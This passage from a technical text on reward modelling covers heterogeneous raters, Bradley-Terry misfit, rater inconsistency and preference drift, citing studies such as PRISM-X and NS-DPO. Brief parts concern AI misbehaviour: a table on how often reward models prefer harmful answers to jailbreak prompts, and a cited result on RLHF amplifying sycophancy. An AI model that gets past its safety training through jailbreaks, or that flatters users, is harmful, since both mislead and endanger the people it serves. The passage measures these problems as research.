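Recruiting more raters brings the average label closer to what the whole population would give, but that population may not share one reward function. If a developer draws a fresh rater at random for every comparison, the records are i.i.d. however much tastes differ, because every label comes from the same mixture of people. Correct centring can still fail, because a label's expected value is the population's average probability of preferring the first response, and there may be no single reward function whose Bradley-Terry probabilities equal those averages.

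### An average of logistic curves

In this example, raters compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. For half of the raters, the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 3. For the other half, both gaps are −1. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with his or her own rewards, so raters in the first group prefer A to B with probability 0.953 and those in the second with probability 0.269. The pooled labels favour A over B 61.1% of the time, or log-odds of 0.45, and favour B over C at the same rate.

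Under a single Bradley-Terry reward, these log-odds would add up to 0.90 for A over C, but the pooled log-odds are only 0.23. The two groups' reward gaps between A and C are 6 and −2. The first group's probability of preferring A was already 95%, so the larger gap hardly changes it, but the second group's falls from 27% to 12%.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the exact condition, which is that some reward function reproduces the pooled log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. Here the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.23 = 0.67, so no reward function reproduces them.

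A developer can still fit the model, but the result depends on how often raters see each pair. The table shows what the fit converges to as the number of comparisons grows.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Fitted gap A–B | Fitted gap B–C | Fitted gap A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| One third each | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 5%, 47.5%, 47.5% | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
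| Mean of the two groups' true gaps, for reference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When A and B are rarely compared directly, the fit ranks them mainly by their results against C. B beats C 61% of the time and A only 56%, so the fit ranks B above A, even though 61% of the labels comparing A with B favour A.

A population's choices can follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly even when raters disagree. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues described earlier, raters differ in the specific way that produces this result, but nothing ensures that real tastes are distributed that way.

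### The pseudo-true reward

The limit of the fit is called the pseudo-true reward. Let $\bar p$ be the probability of preferring the first response, averaged over the sampled raters, and let $q$ be the sampled mix of prompts and pairs. The pseudo-true reward is the function in the model class $\mathcal R$ that comes closest to $\bar p$ on average over $q$:

$$r^\dagger=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x,y_1,y_2)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)\Big].$$

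The KL divergence here is the expected log-likelihood lost by predicting with $r$ instead of the true average probability. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the expected log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood converges to $r^\dagger$ if the minimum is unique.

At the minimum, the fit still has errors on individual pairs, but they cancel across the mix of pairs. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fit predicts that A beats B 55.7% of the time, 5.4 points too low, and that A beats C 61.2% of the time, 5.4 points too high. With a different mix, these errors would no longer cancel, so the minimum would move.

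With a fresh rater for each comparison, the estimate's error relative to $r^\dagger$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as for a correct model. After a million comparisons with equal shares, the standard error of the fitted A–B gap is about 0.003. The 95% interval, 0.23 ± 0.006, excludes both groups' gaps (3 and −1) and their mean. Repeated labels from the same raters would widen the interval.

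*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives the same behaviour for a related model with normal noise and a parameter that varies by rater. A fit that ignores these differences generally converges to a pseudo-true score vector instead of the true one, and its covariance has the same sandwich form as for rankings. A sandwich standard error therefore correctly measures the uncertainty around the pseudo-true value, but not how far that value is from the reward the developer wanted.

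That distance can change the sign of an effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, split into two classes of two. The average true log-odds in comparisons between the classes favour one class, but the Bradley-Terry optimum gives that class the lower mean reward.

Assigning each model a single reward fits real votes with a small but detectable error. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no reward can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After a correction for noise, the best single reward loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, while an evenly split vote carries one bit.

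Those votes pool many prompts and raters, so they do not show how large the misfit is for individual responses. Xing also notes that pooling alone can produce cycles. The paper's own explanation is that people have limited attention and miss some large differences in quality, so their votes on those pairs are close to even. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Hidden context and Borda count

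In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that a regularized Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared and the reward function can take any form. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives.

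*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows with an explicit system of equations that, at the maximum of the fitting objective, the fitted rewards must reproduce each response's observed average win rate, apart from a regularization term. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates.

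Borda count does not account for how strongly each rater prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly have high incomes. The majority slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the minority need that information badly. Including it gives a higher average reward, but the fitted reward model scores leaving it out higher. The fitted order can differ from the average-reward order even when the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair. The two orders agree if the variation that hidden context adds to each response's reward is independent and identically distributed across responses, and its distribution meets a mild condition on its shape.

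A response's win rate also depends on which responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses, A, B and C, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. When C makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the fitted reward ranks B highest, as the average reward does. When C makes up 4%, the fitted reward ranks A highest. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies of a response can also shift the standard fit substantially, and they propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others.

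Shirali and colleagues examined how often such reversals might occur by estimating rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. A model converted the survey answers into rewards, so the 20% rate may not carry over to chatbot responses.

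Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. Raters judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the rest. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
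|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, scored by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the last row predicts a spread of rewards for each response, and scoring by a low percentile of that spread penalizes responses on which the two instructions conflict. This does not require data on which instruction applied to each record. However, the model assumes that the rewards of the two compared responses are independent draws, which pairwise labels cannot test.

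### What pairwise labels cannot reveal

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies raters whose rewards follow a joint normal distribution, so someone who likes one response may be more likely to like another. It proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same set of pairwise preference probabilities.

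In the simplest case, three responses A, B and C have equal average reward and equal spread. Raters then split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. If each rater instead picks the best of the three, the correlations affect the result. When tastes for the three are independent, each response wins a third of the time. When A and B are near-copies that the same people like, C wins about half the time and A and B about a quarter each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and correlations, up to a shift and a scale that choices cannot reveal. The proof relies on the normal distribution, and their estimator for $n$ items combines on the order of $n^2$ triples, up to logarithmic factors, which is hard to meet when most responses appear in only a few records.

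The average reward is equally hard to recover from anonymous pairs. All the following populations prefer A to B 61% of the time:

- everyone has a gap of 0.45
- half have a gap of 3 and half a gap of −1, for a mean of 1
- nine in ten have a gap of 0.75 and the tenth a gap of −8, for a mean of about −0.13.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average reward using comparisons from raters who disagree, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. Procaccia and colleagues show that with only two raters and two responses, the error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large.

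Knowing which rater gave each label removes some of the ambiguity. If each rater compares A and B twice, with fresh noise each time, 49% choose A both times in a population split between gaps of 3 and −1, compared with 37% in a population where everyone has a gap of 0.45. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much the gaps vary, then correct the fit for that variation to a first approximation.

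An exact method is available if a representative of every group labels each comparison. Suppose there are $U$ equally large groups with gaps $g_1,\dots,g_U$. Among the comparisons on which all the representatives agree, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(-g_u)}=e^{g_1+\dots+g_U}.$$

Dividing the log-odds by $U$ gives the average gap. In the worked example the odds are $e^{2}$, so this gives the correct average gap, 1. However, the two groups agree on A and B only 29% of the time, and the method discards the other comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any consistent method that fits the policy directly must also discard the comparisons on which groups disagree.

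They also relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, who favoured long, short and medium texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. The gain is modest, and the simulation produced unanimous labels by resampling each pair until the types agreed, which no real panel would do.

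### Rater-specific models and PRISM

Another option is to fit a reward function for each rater or group and average the results. This uses every label, but the data must record who gave each one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that users cannot be grouped when they are unlabelled and may provide only one comparison each.

PRISM, the source of the example about the South African president, does link each score to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants who held 8,011 conversations with language models and gave 68,371 scores. That is about 46 scores per person, far too few to fit a separate model with thousands of weights for each, so a rater-specific model must share information between people.

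In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model helps. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRISM. One used DPO on all participants' pooled preferences. The other also learned a short code for each participant, a weighted mixture of components shared by all participants. About two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned versions, the untuned model, and a model given a written description of the participant.

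| Model | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Tuned with personal codes | 31.8% |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Untuned | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the gain over the untuned model came from pooled tuning. The difference between the pooled and personal versions was of borderline significance for first responses (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests) and not significant in the rankings after full conversations. The personal version scored 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale.

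This does not show that people's preferences hardly differ. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can pick up preferences that go with certain kinds of prompt. Forty-six scores may also be too few to learn a personal code well. Changed tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of the returning participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied.

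### Raters who contradict themselves

Rater-specific models assume that each rater has stable preferences to learn. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters give answers without holding any opinion. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a participant scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the exchange was too trivial to have a preference about.

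The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency, since under it a rater will often reverse a choice between two close responses. Random answering does more damage. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the fitted gap shrinks just as it did when the software reversed one label in ten. The responses still keep their order if the coin flips are spread evenly over all pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for uneven effects in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they computed

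$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for equally many of the rater's prompts, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the theme explains none of the variation in the rater's scores. They then split the raters at the median ratio. To imitate small annotation panels, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, either from the whole pool or from one half, and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50.

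Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as the shift that filtering causes, but if the halves are equally large, removing one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In their appendix, 17 prompts flip when only consistent raters vote and 11 flip when only inconsistent ones do. The 18.6% figure implies a total of about 91 prompts if it counts only the 17 flips, or about 150 if it counts all 28. Some flips would occur by chance with any half of the panel, and comparing the results with random halves would show how many.

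The ratio can also misjudge reliability, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who scores every prompt about self-injury at 95 counts as consistent, while one who separates mild prompts from severe ones can count as inconsistent. Some of the raters filtered out may therefore be more discriminating or more permissive rather than unreliable. Removing them changes whose judgments the reward model learns, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this improves the model. Repeating identical items, as happened by accident in PRISM, is a cleaner test of whether a rater has a stable view.

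### When the average is the intended target

A developer who offers everyone the same model must combine conflicting preferences, and averaging the raters' rewards is a reasonable choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the raters' rewards give a ranking that is the same for all rewards consistent with the population's preferences. Equal weights treat people equally, which supports using the average reward, but pooled labels do not determine that average.

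The better defence of pooling is that the developer may want to know which response more people would choose. The pooled probability $\bar p$ is then the right target, and the fit is its closest approximation within the model class. The generalization bounds based on uniform convergence still apply, because they compare the fit with the best function in that class and do not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Giving little weight to intense preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

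The raters must represent the people whose average preferences the developer wants. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues balanced only gender, where they could, and they report that the full sample skews towards White, Western and English-speaking people. Without weighting, a rater who gives a hundred times as many labels as another also has a hundred times the influence. Weighting each label by the inverse of the number of labels its rater gave corrects this, but it cannot make up for groups missing from the sample or undo changes that earlier models have made to the raters' tastes.

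The choice of rater for a comparison must not depend on the responses either. Suppose that in the worked example the first group labels only A against B, and the second group only B against C. The fit then gives A a reward of 3, C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, which ranks B last even though its reward is in the middle for every rater. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents this.

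## Comparisons collected over time

Assigning raters to pairs at random keeps differences in raters' tastes from being mistaken for differences between responses, but labels can also depend on when raters give them. In serial dependence, the reward function stays fixed, but labels given close together tend to deviate from it in the same direction, which makes the estimate less precise. In drift, the reward function itself changes, so old labels are evidence about a reward that no longer applies.

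Developers often can't tell serial dependence from drift in a short dataset. If raters' liking for short answers rises and falls over two years, three months of labels will show only a trend. A developer who wants the long-run average preference should treat the trend as serial dependence and keep collecting labels, while one who wants a model that matches current preferences should treat it as drift and favour recent labels.

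### Labels that resemble their neighbours

A rater's judgment of one pair can influence their judgment of the next. A tired rater may stay careless until the end of a session. A news story about a chatbot's mistake, or a reminder from the developer to penalize padding, can change how everyone labels for a few days.

Let $\phi$ now stand for the correlation between a label and the next one, and suppose that labels $k$ places apart have correlation $\phi^k$. For large $n$, the average of $n$ labels with variance $s^2$ then has variance

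$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\big(1+2\phi+2\phi^2+\cdots\big)=\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi},$$

so the effective sample size is $n(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$. A correlation of 0.5 leaves a third of the sample, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves about one label in nineteen. For a fixed $\phi$ below 1, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the average converges to the right value if each label has the right mean over the long run.

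If a rater repeats the previous verdict half the time, consecutive labels have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the labels are fresh judgments, but n labels are only as informative as n/3 independent ones, because the runs of repeats vary in length and the longest runs carry the most weight.

As with shared raters, the correlation that matters for a reward model is between the products of feature difference and noise, so the order of the prompts affects the result. If raters label all the medical prompts in one week, their mood that week becomes part of the estimated reward for medical answers.

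Fatigue can also cause a lasting bias if tired raters answer at random, because their answers shrink the fitted reward gaps, just as answers from raters with no opinion do.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of these effects. It analyses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Chatbot Arena voters can also mark both answers as bad.

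The votes show no sign that a strong answer makes the next ones look worse. When the better model in a voter's previous comparison was 100 rating points stronger, the next vote was 0.11 percentage points less likely to be "both are bad", with a standard error of 0.09.

Shared events mattered more. When Chen and colleagues allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair of models, the standard error of the monthly trend in "both are bad" votes was 0.07 points. When they also allowed for shocks that affect all votes in a calendar week, it rose to 0.18, about 6.6 times the variance. A trend over time is unusually sensitive to such shocks, so the loss of precision for a reward gap is probably smaller. If the data span many weeks, a developer can allow for weekly shocks by using weeks as the clusters in the cluster-robust formula from the discussion of shared raters.

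### Mixing and independent blocks

A generalization bound must hold for a whole class of reward functions at once, so a formula for the variance of one average is not enough. Theorists instead assume that the data are mixing. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) explains that events further apart in a mixing time series are closer to independent.

A common mixing condition uses a coefficient $\beta(a)$, which measures how much, on average, knowing all the records up to some point changes the probabilities of events at least $a$ records later. The series is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(a)$ goes to zero as $a$ grows. For a rater who repeats the previous verdict with probability $\phi$ and otherwise flips a fair coin, $\beta(a)=\phi^a/2$.

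The proof turns such a series into nearly independent pieces. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) traces the technique to Bernstein (1927) and Yu (1994). It has four steps:

1. Cut the $m$ records, in order of collection, into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ records each.
2. Set every second block aside, so that $a$ records separate each remaining block from the next.
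3. Replace the remaining $\mu$ blocks with imaginary ones that have the same distribution but are independent of each other. This changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.
4. Apply the i.i.d. argument with each block as a single draw, then do the same for the blocks set aside.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh used these blocks in 2009 to prove a uniform convergence bound for stationary $\beta$-mixing data. As *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) restates it, the bound has the class-capacity term for $\mu$ independent records instead of $m$, and approximating the data by independent blocks adds $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ to the failure probability.

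With 100,000 comparisons and $\phi=0.5$, blocks of 20 records give $\mu=2{,}500$ and an added failure probability of 0.0024. In the bound, the 100,000 comparisons therefore count as 2,500 independent ones, although for a simple average they are equivalent to about 33,000.

The bound shrinks faster when the dependence fades faster. If $\beta(a)$ falls exponentially, the blocks need to grow only as $\log m$, and the bound shrinks as $\sqrt{\log m/m}$. If $\beta(a)$ falls only as $1/a$, the blocks must grow as $\sqrt m$, and the bound shrinks as $m^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The actual error can shrink faster than the bound. For example, when the sum of $\beta(a)$ over all distances is finite, the variance of an average still falls in proportion to $1/m$.

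Blocks also work in proofs based on stability. The i.i.d. proof replaces a single record with a fresh one, while *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) replaces a whole block.

Blocking cannot help if the dependence never fades. In the example of two panels and a coin, labels given a year apart agree as often as adjacent labels do, so $\beta(a)$ is the same at every distance. The method also requires stationarity, so it does not apply to data with lasting drift.

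### Strained raters: a hypothesis and a planned audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labels could change over time because sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm every day, changes what raters prefer. Strained raters would favour replies that immediately validate a user's feelings and delay practical advice. The paper offers a model, five predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements of raters.

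Suppose the hypothesis is true, that 20% of labels come from strained raters, and that strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting reply. In the model, the pooled preference for that reply then rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. This shift is the same whether or not strained raters resemble each other, and collecting more labels does not remove it.

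Correlation between raters affects only the precision, through the design effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among such raters.

Strain could cause either failure. It produces serial dependence if it fluctuates around a stable average, and drift if the share of strained raters keeps rising. If that share stays constant, the pooled preferences are stable, but they are biased if the developer wants the preferences of unstrained raters.

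The first prediction is that raters will prefer validating replies more strongly as they see more distressing content. It is the only prediction directly about raters, and testing it requires private data on individual raters. The other four are about the text that trained models produce.

The planned pilot would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. It would test whether the proposed text measures are reliable and whether they distinguish prompts about distress from neutral ones. GPT-4o, not a human panel, judged the new comparisons used to tune this model, so the pilot cannot show whether strain changes human preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot would not identify the cause of any pattern in the results.

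Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where reports describe repeated exposure to violent material and little support. Much less evidence exists about people who compare chatbot answers. A developer with timestamps and rater IDs could check whether labels change within a session or after a series of distressing prompts. If the labels stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis that strain affects them becomes less likely.

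### How much old data to keep

When the reward drifts, each old comparison reduces noise but adds bias. Suppose that a developer wants to predict today's preferences and fits the model to the most recent $m$ comparisons. The noise contributes an error of $c/\sqrt m$. If going back one comparison further adds at most $\Delta$ to the bias, the total error is at most

$$E(m)=\frac{c}{\sqrt m}+\Delta m .$$

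Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta=c/(2m^{3/2})$, so the best window and its error are

$$m^*=\Big(\frac{c}{2\Delta}\Big)^{2/3},\qquad E(m^*)=3\Big(\frac{c^2\Delta}{4}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The table takes $c=2$ and $\Delta=0.00001$, which means that 1,000 comparisons' worth of drift can shift a predicted probability by one percentage point.

| Most recent comparisons used | Noise | Largest possible bias | Bound on the error |
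|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.094 |
| 2,150 (best window) | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.006 |

With all 100,000 comparisons, the bound exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative because an error in a probability can't be larger than 1. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every comparison were as outdated as the oldest. Under steady drift, the average comparison is only half as old as the oldest, so the best window is about 3,400 comparisons, with an error of 0.051.

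Once the dataset is larger than the best window, collecting for more months does not reduce the error further. Collecting more comparisons per month still does. Preferences drift over time, however many comparisons are collected, so doubling the monthly rate halves the drift per comparison. The error is proportional to the cube root of that drift, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons per month.

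The same trade-off appears in the theory of learning under distribution drift, which goes back to Helmbold and Long (1991) and Bartlett (1992). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) summarize the main result in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. For a class of binary classifiers with VC dimension $\nu$, training on the last $r$ records gives a statistical error of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ and a drift error of order $r\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance between consecutive distributions. The best choice of $r$ gives an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, and no method can improve on that order in general.

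The cube root comes from noisy labels. With noiseless labels, the statistical error would fall roughly as $\nu/r$, and the best window would give an error of order $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$.

A developer rarely knows $\Delta$. Mazzetto and Upfal therefore start from the newest record and keep doubling the window. At each step, they compare the average losses over the last $r$ and the last $2r$ records for every function in the class, and stop when the largest difference is too big to be noise. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) also gives a method that works without knowing the drift rate in advance when the labelling rule changes over time.

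Mazzetto and Upfal's method requires a comparison over the whole class of functions, which is hard to compute when the reward model is a large network. It also assumes that records are independent, so it could treat one unusual week as drift and discard useful data. It targets the distribution of the newest record, so any drift between collection and use adds error.

### Dynamic Bradley-Terry models and NS-DPO

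A dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on the date $t$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

Statisticians have used paired-comparison models for sports teams, whose strength changes over a season. A standard fit that ignores dates converges to a single pseudo-true reward for the whole collection period. If the reward gap between two responses moves steadily from 1 to −1, with equally many labels at every date, the fitted gap converges to 0, although raters now clearly prefer the second response. Estimating the current reward requires assuming a limit on how fast the reward can change, because without one, old labels provide no information about the present.

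Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this model to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), gives old labels less weight. At the current time step $T$, it maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is DPO's implicit reward and $\gamma$, now a discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a label that is 20 steps older counts 36% as much. If every step has equally many comparisons, the discounted data are about as precise as 39 steps of equally weighted data.

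The paper's theorem bounds the regret of the trained policy under the preferences at step $T$. It assumes linear features that the data cover well and a number of comparisons per step that stays between two fixed limits. It also assumes a drift budget, a known limit $B_T$ on the total movement of the weights:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\|\le B_T .$$

With $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the stated regret is of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof splits the error into a learning error from label noise and a tracking error from drift. It bounds the learning error with the inequality of Hsu and colleagues used for Lemma 3.1 and assumes that the noise is i.i.d., so the theorem does not cover serial dependence.

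The theorem cannot hold under the drift budget alone. Suppose the reward stays constant while the data are collected and changes only at the last step, just before evaluation. The change fits within a fixed budget, but no label reflects it, so no method can make the regret vanish. The error in the proof is to spread the effect of each change over all $T$ steps, which understates the effect of late changes. This part of the proof works, up to a constant, if the drift is spread evenly enough that no single change exceeds a fixed multiple of $B_T/T$.

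Under evenly spread drift, a different discount gives a better rate. The learning and tracking parts of the paper's regret bound are then of order

$$\sqrt{d(1-\gamma)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt d\,B_T}{T(1-\gamma)} .$$

They balance when $1-\gamma$ is proportional to $(B_T/T)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt d\,(B_T/T)^{1/3}$, with the same cube root as in the window calculation. For a fixed budget, the regret falls as $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$. But if the reward moves by the same amount at every step, $B_T/T$ stays constant and the bound does not shrink.

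Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. The language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat, with 100 time steps of training data and a test set at step 101.

| Simulated change | Training comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a reward with eight features rotate between steps 33 and 66 (no language model) | 2,000 | NS-DPO has over 80% accuracy for $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97; standard DPO does clearly worse |
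| Survey answers move gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | 10,000 | Over 60% accuracy with NS-DPO, about 55% with standard methods |
| Labels switch from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | NS-DPO is up to about 20 points better when the switch is late and reverses most labels |
| Labels move gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety | 15,000 | NS-DPO is over 10 points better |

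Discounting helps because it gives recent labels more weight. In the late switch, the labels change at step 81, so only 20% of the training data follow the new rule, but with $\gamma=0.95$ these data carry 65% of the total weight. NS-DPO matched standard DPO when there was no drift or when the switch reversed at most 70% of the labels. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, perhaps because the model had never seen step 101 in training.

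These results show that discounting can work when preferences change a great deal. They don't show that real preferences change this way, because no one changed their mind in any of the experiments. For the data on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, which a developer would have to estimate. A simple window of the last 33 steps eventually did about as well as NS-DPO in the eight-feature test, though it took longer to train.

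### Drift in real votes

The Arena votes show drift, mostly in how often voters reject both answers. For the same pair of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise was still 1.63 points after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Among votes from the same network address, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so a changing pool of voters does not explain the trend. One possible cause is that people came to expect more as models improved.

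Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of about ±0.26. The share had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May 2023 level.

This drift would therefore have had little effect on a Bradley-Terry fit to decisive votes from 2024. Pooling judgments of whether a single answer is acceptable would have been riskier, because the same answer was more likely to fail in August than in January. The flat share is also only an average, so a growing preference for short answers could help some models and hurt others without changing how often the stronger model wins overall.

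If a project collected 1,900 comparisons a month and its labels drifted as fast as the "both are bad" votes did in 2024 (1.91 points a month), $\Delta$ would be about 0.00001. The best window would then be 2,150 comparisons, or a little over a month of data. If the labels drifted by 0.26 points a month, the upper end of the interval for decisive votes, the best window would be about 8,200 comparisons, or more than four months of data.

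*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings from different groups of votes, using about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 newer models. Grouping the votes by language separated the models much more than grouping them by hour did. This suggests that the time of a vote matters less than the voter's language, but hourly groups cannot show a slow change over months.

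Asking the same people the same question again gives a more direct measure. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

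This figure alone is not evidence of drift, because even under a fixed Bradley-Terry reward, a person departs from their usual choice 20% of the time when the reward gap is 1.4 and 6% of the time when it is 2.7. Answers were also less stable for harder comparisons, as the model predicts for small gaps.

Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence by fitting a separate model to each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions agreed, which noise around a fixed reward would not produce. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which may have been because they had thought the decisions through or because they were tired. Decisions about kidneys may also change over time in different ways than preferences between chatbot answers do.

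### Training on earlier dates and testing on later ones

To check for drift, a developer can train on earlier comparisons, test on later ones, and compare the accuracy with that of a random split of the same size. In the earlier example with labels from March and October, a random split gives 60% accuracy, but a model trained on March's labels predicts only 40% of October's correctly. The public Arena data used by Moondra and colleagues have timestamps but no voter IDs, so they can be split by date but not by rater.

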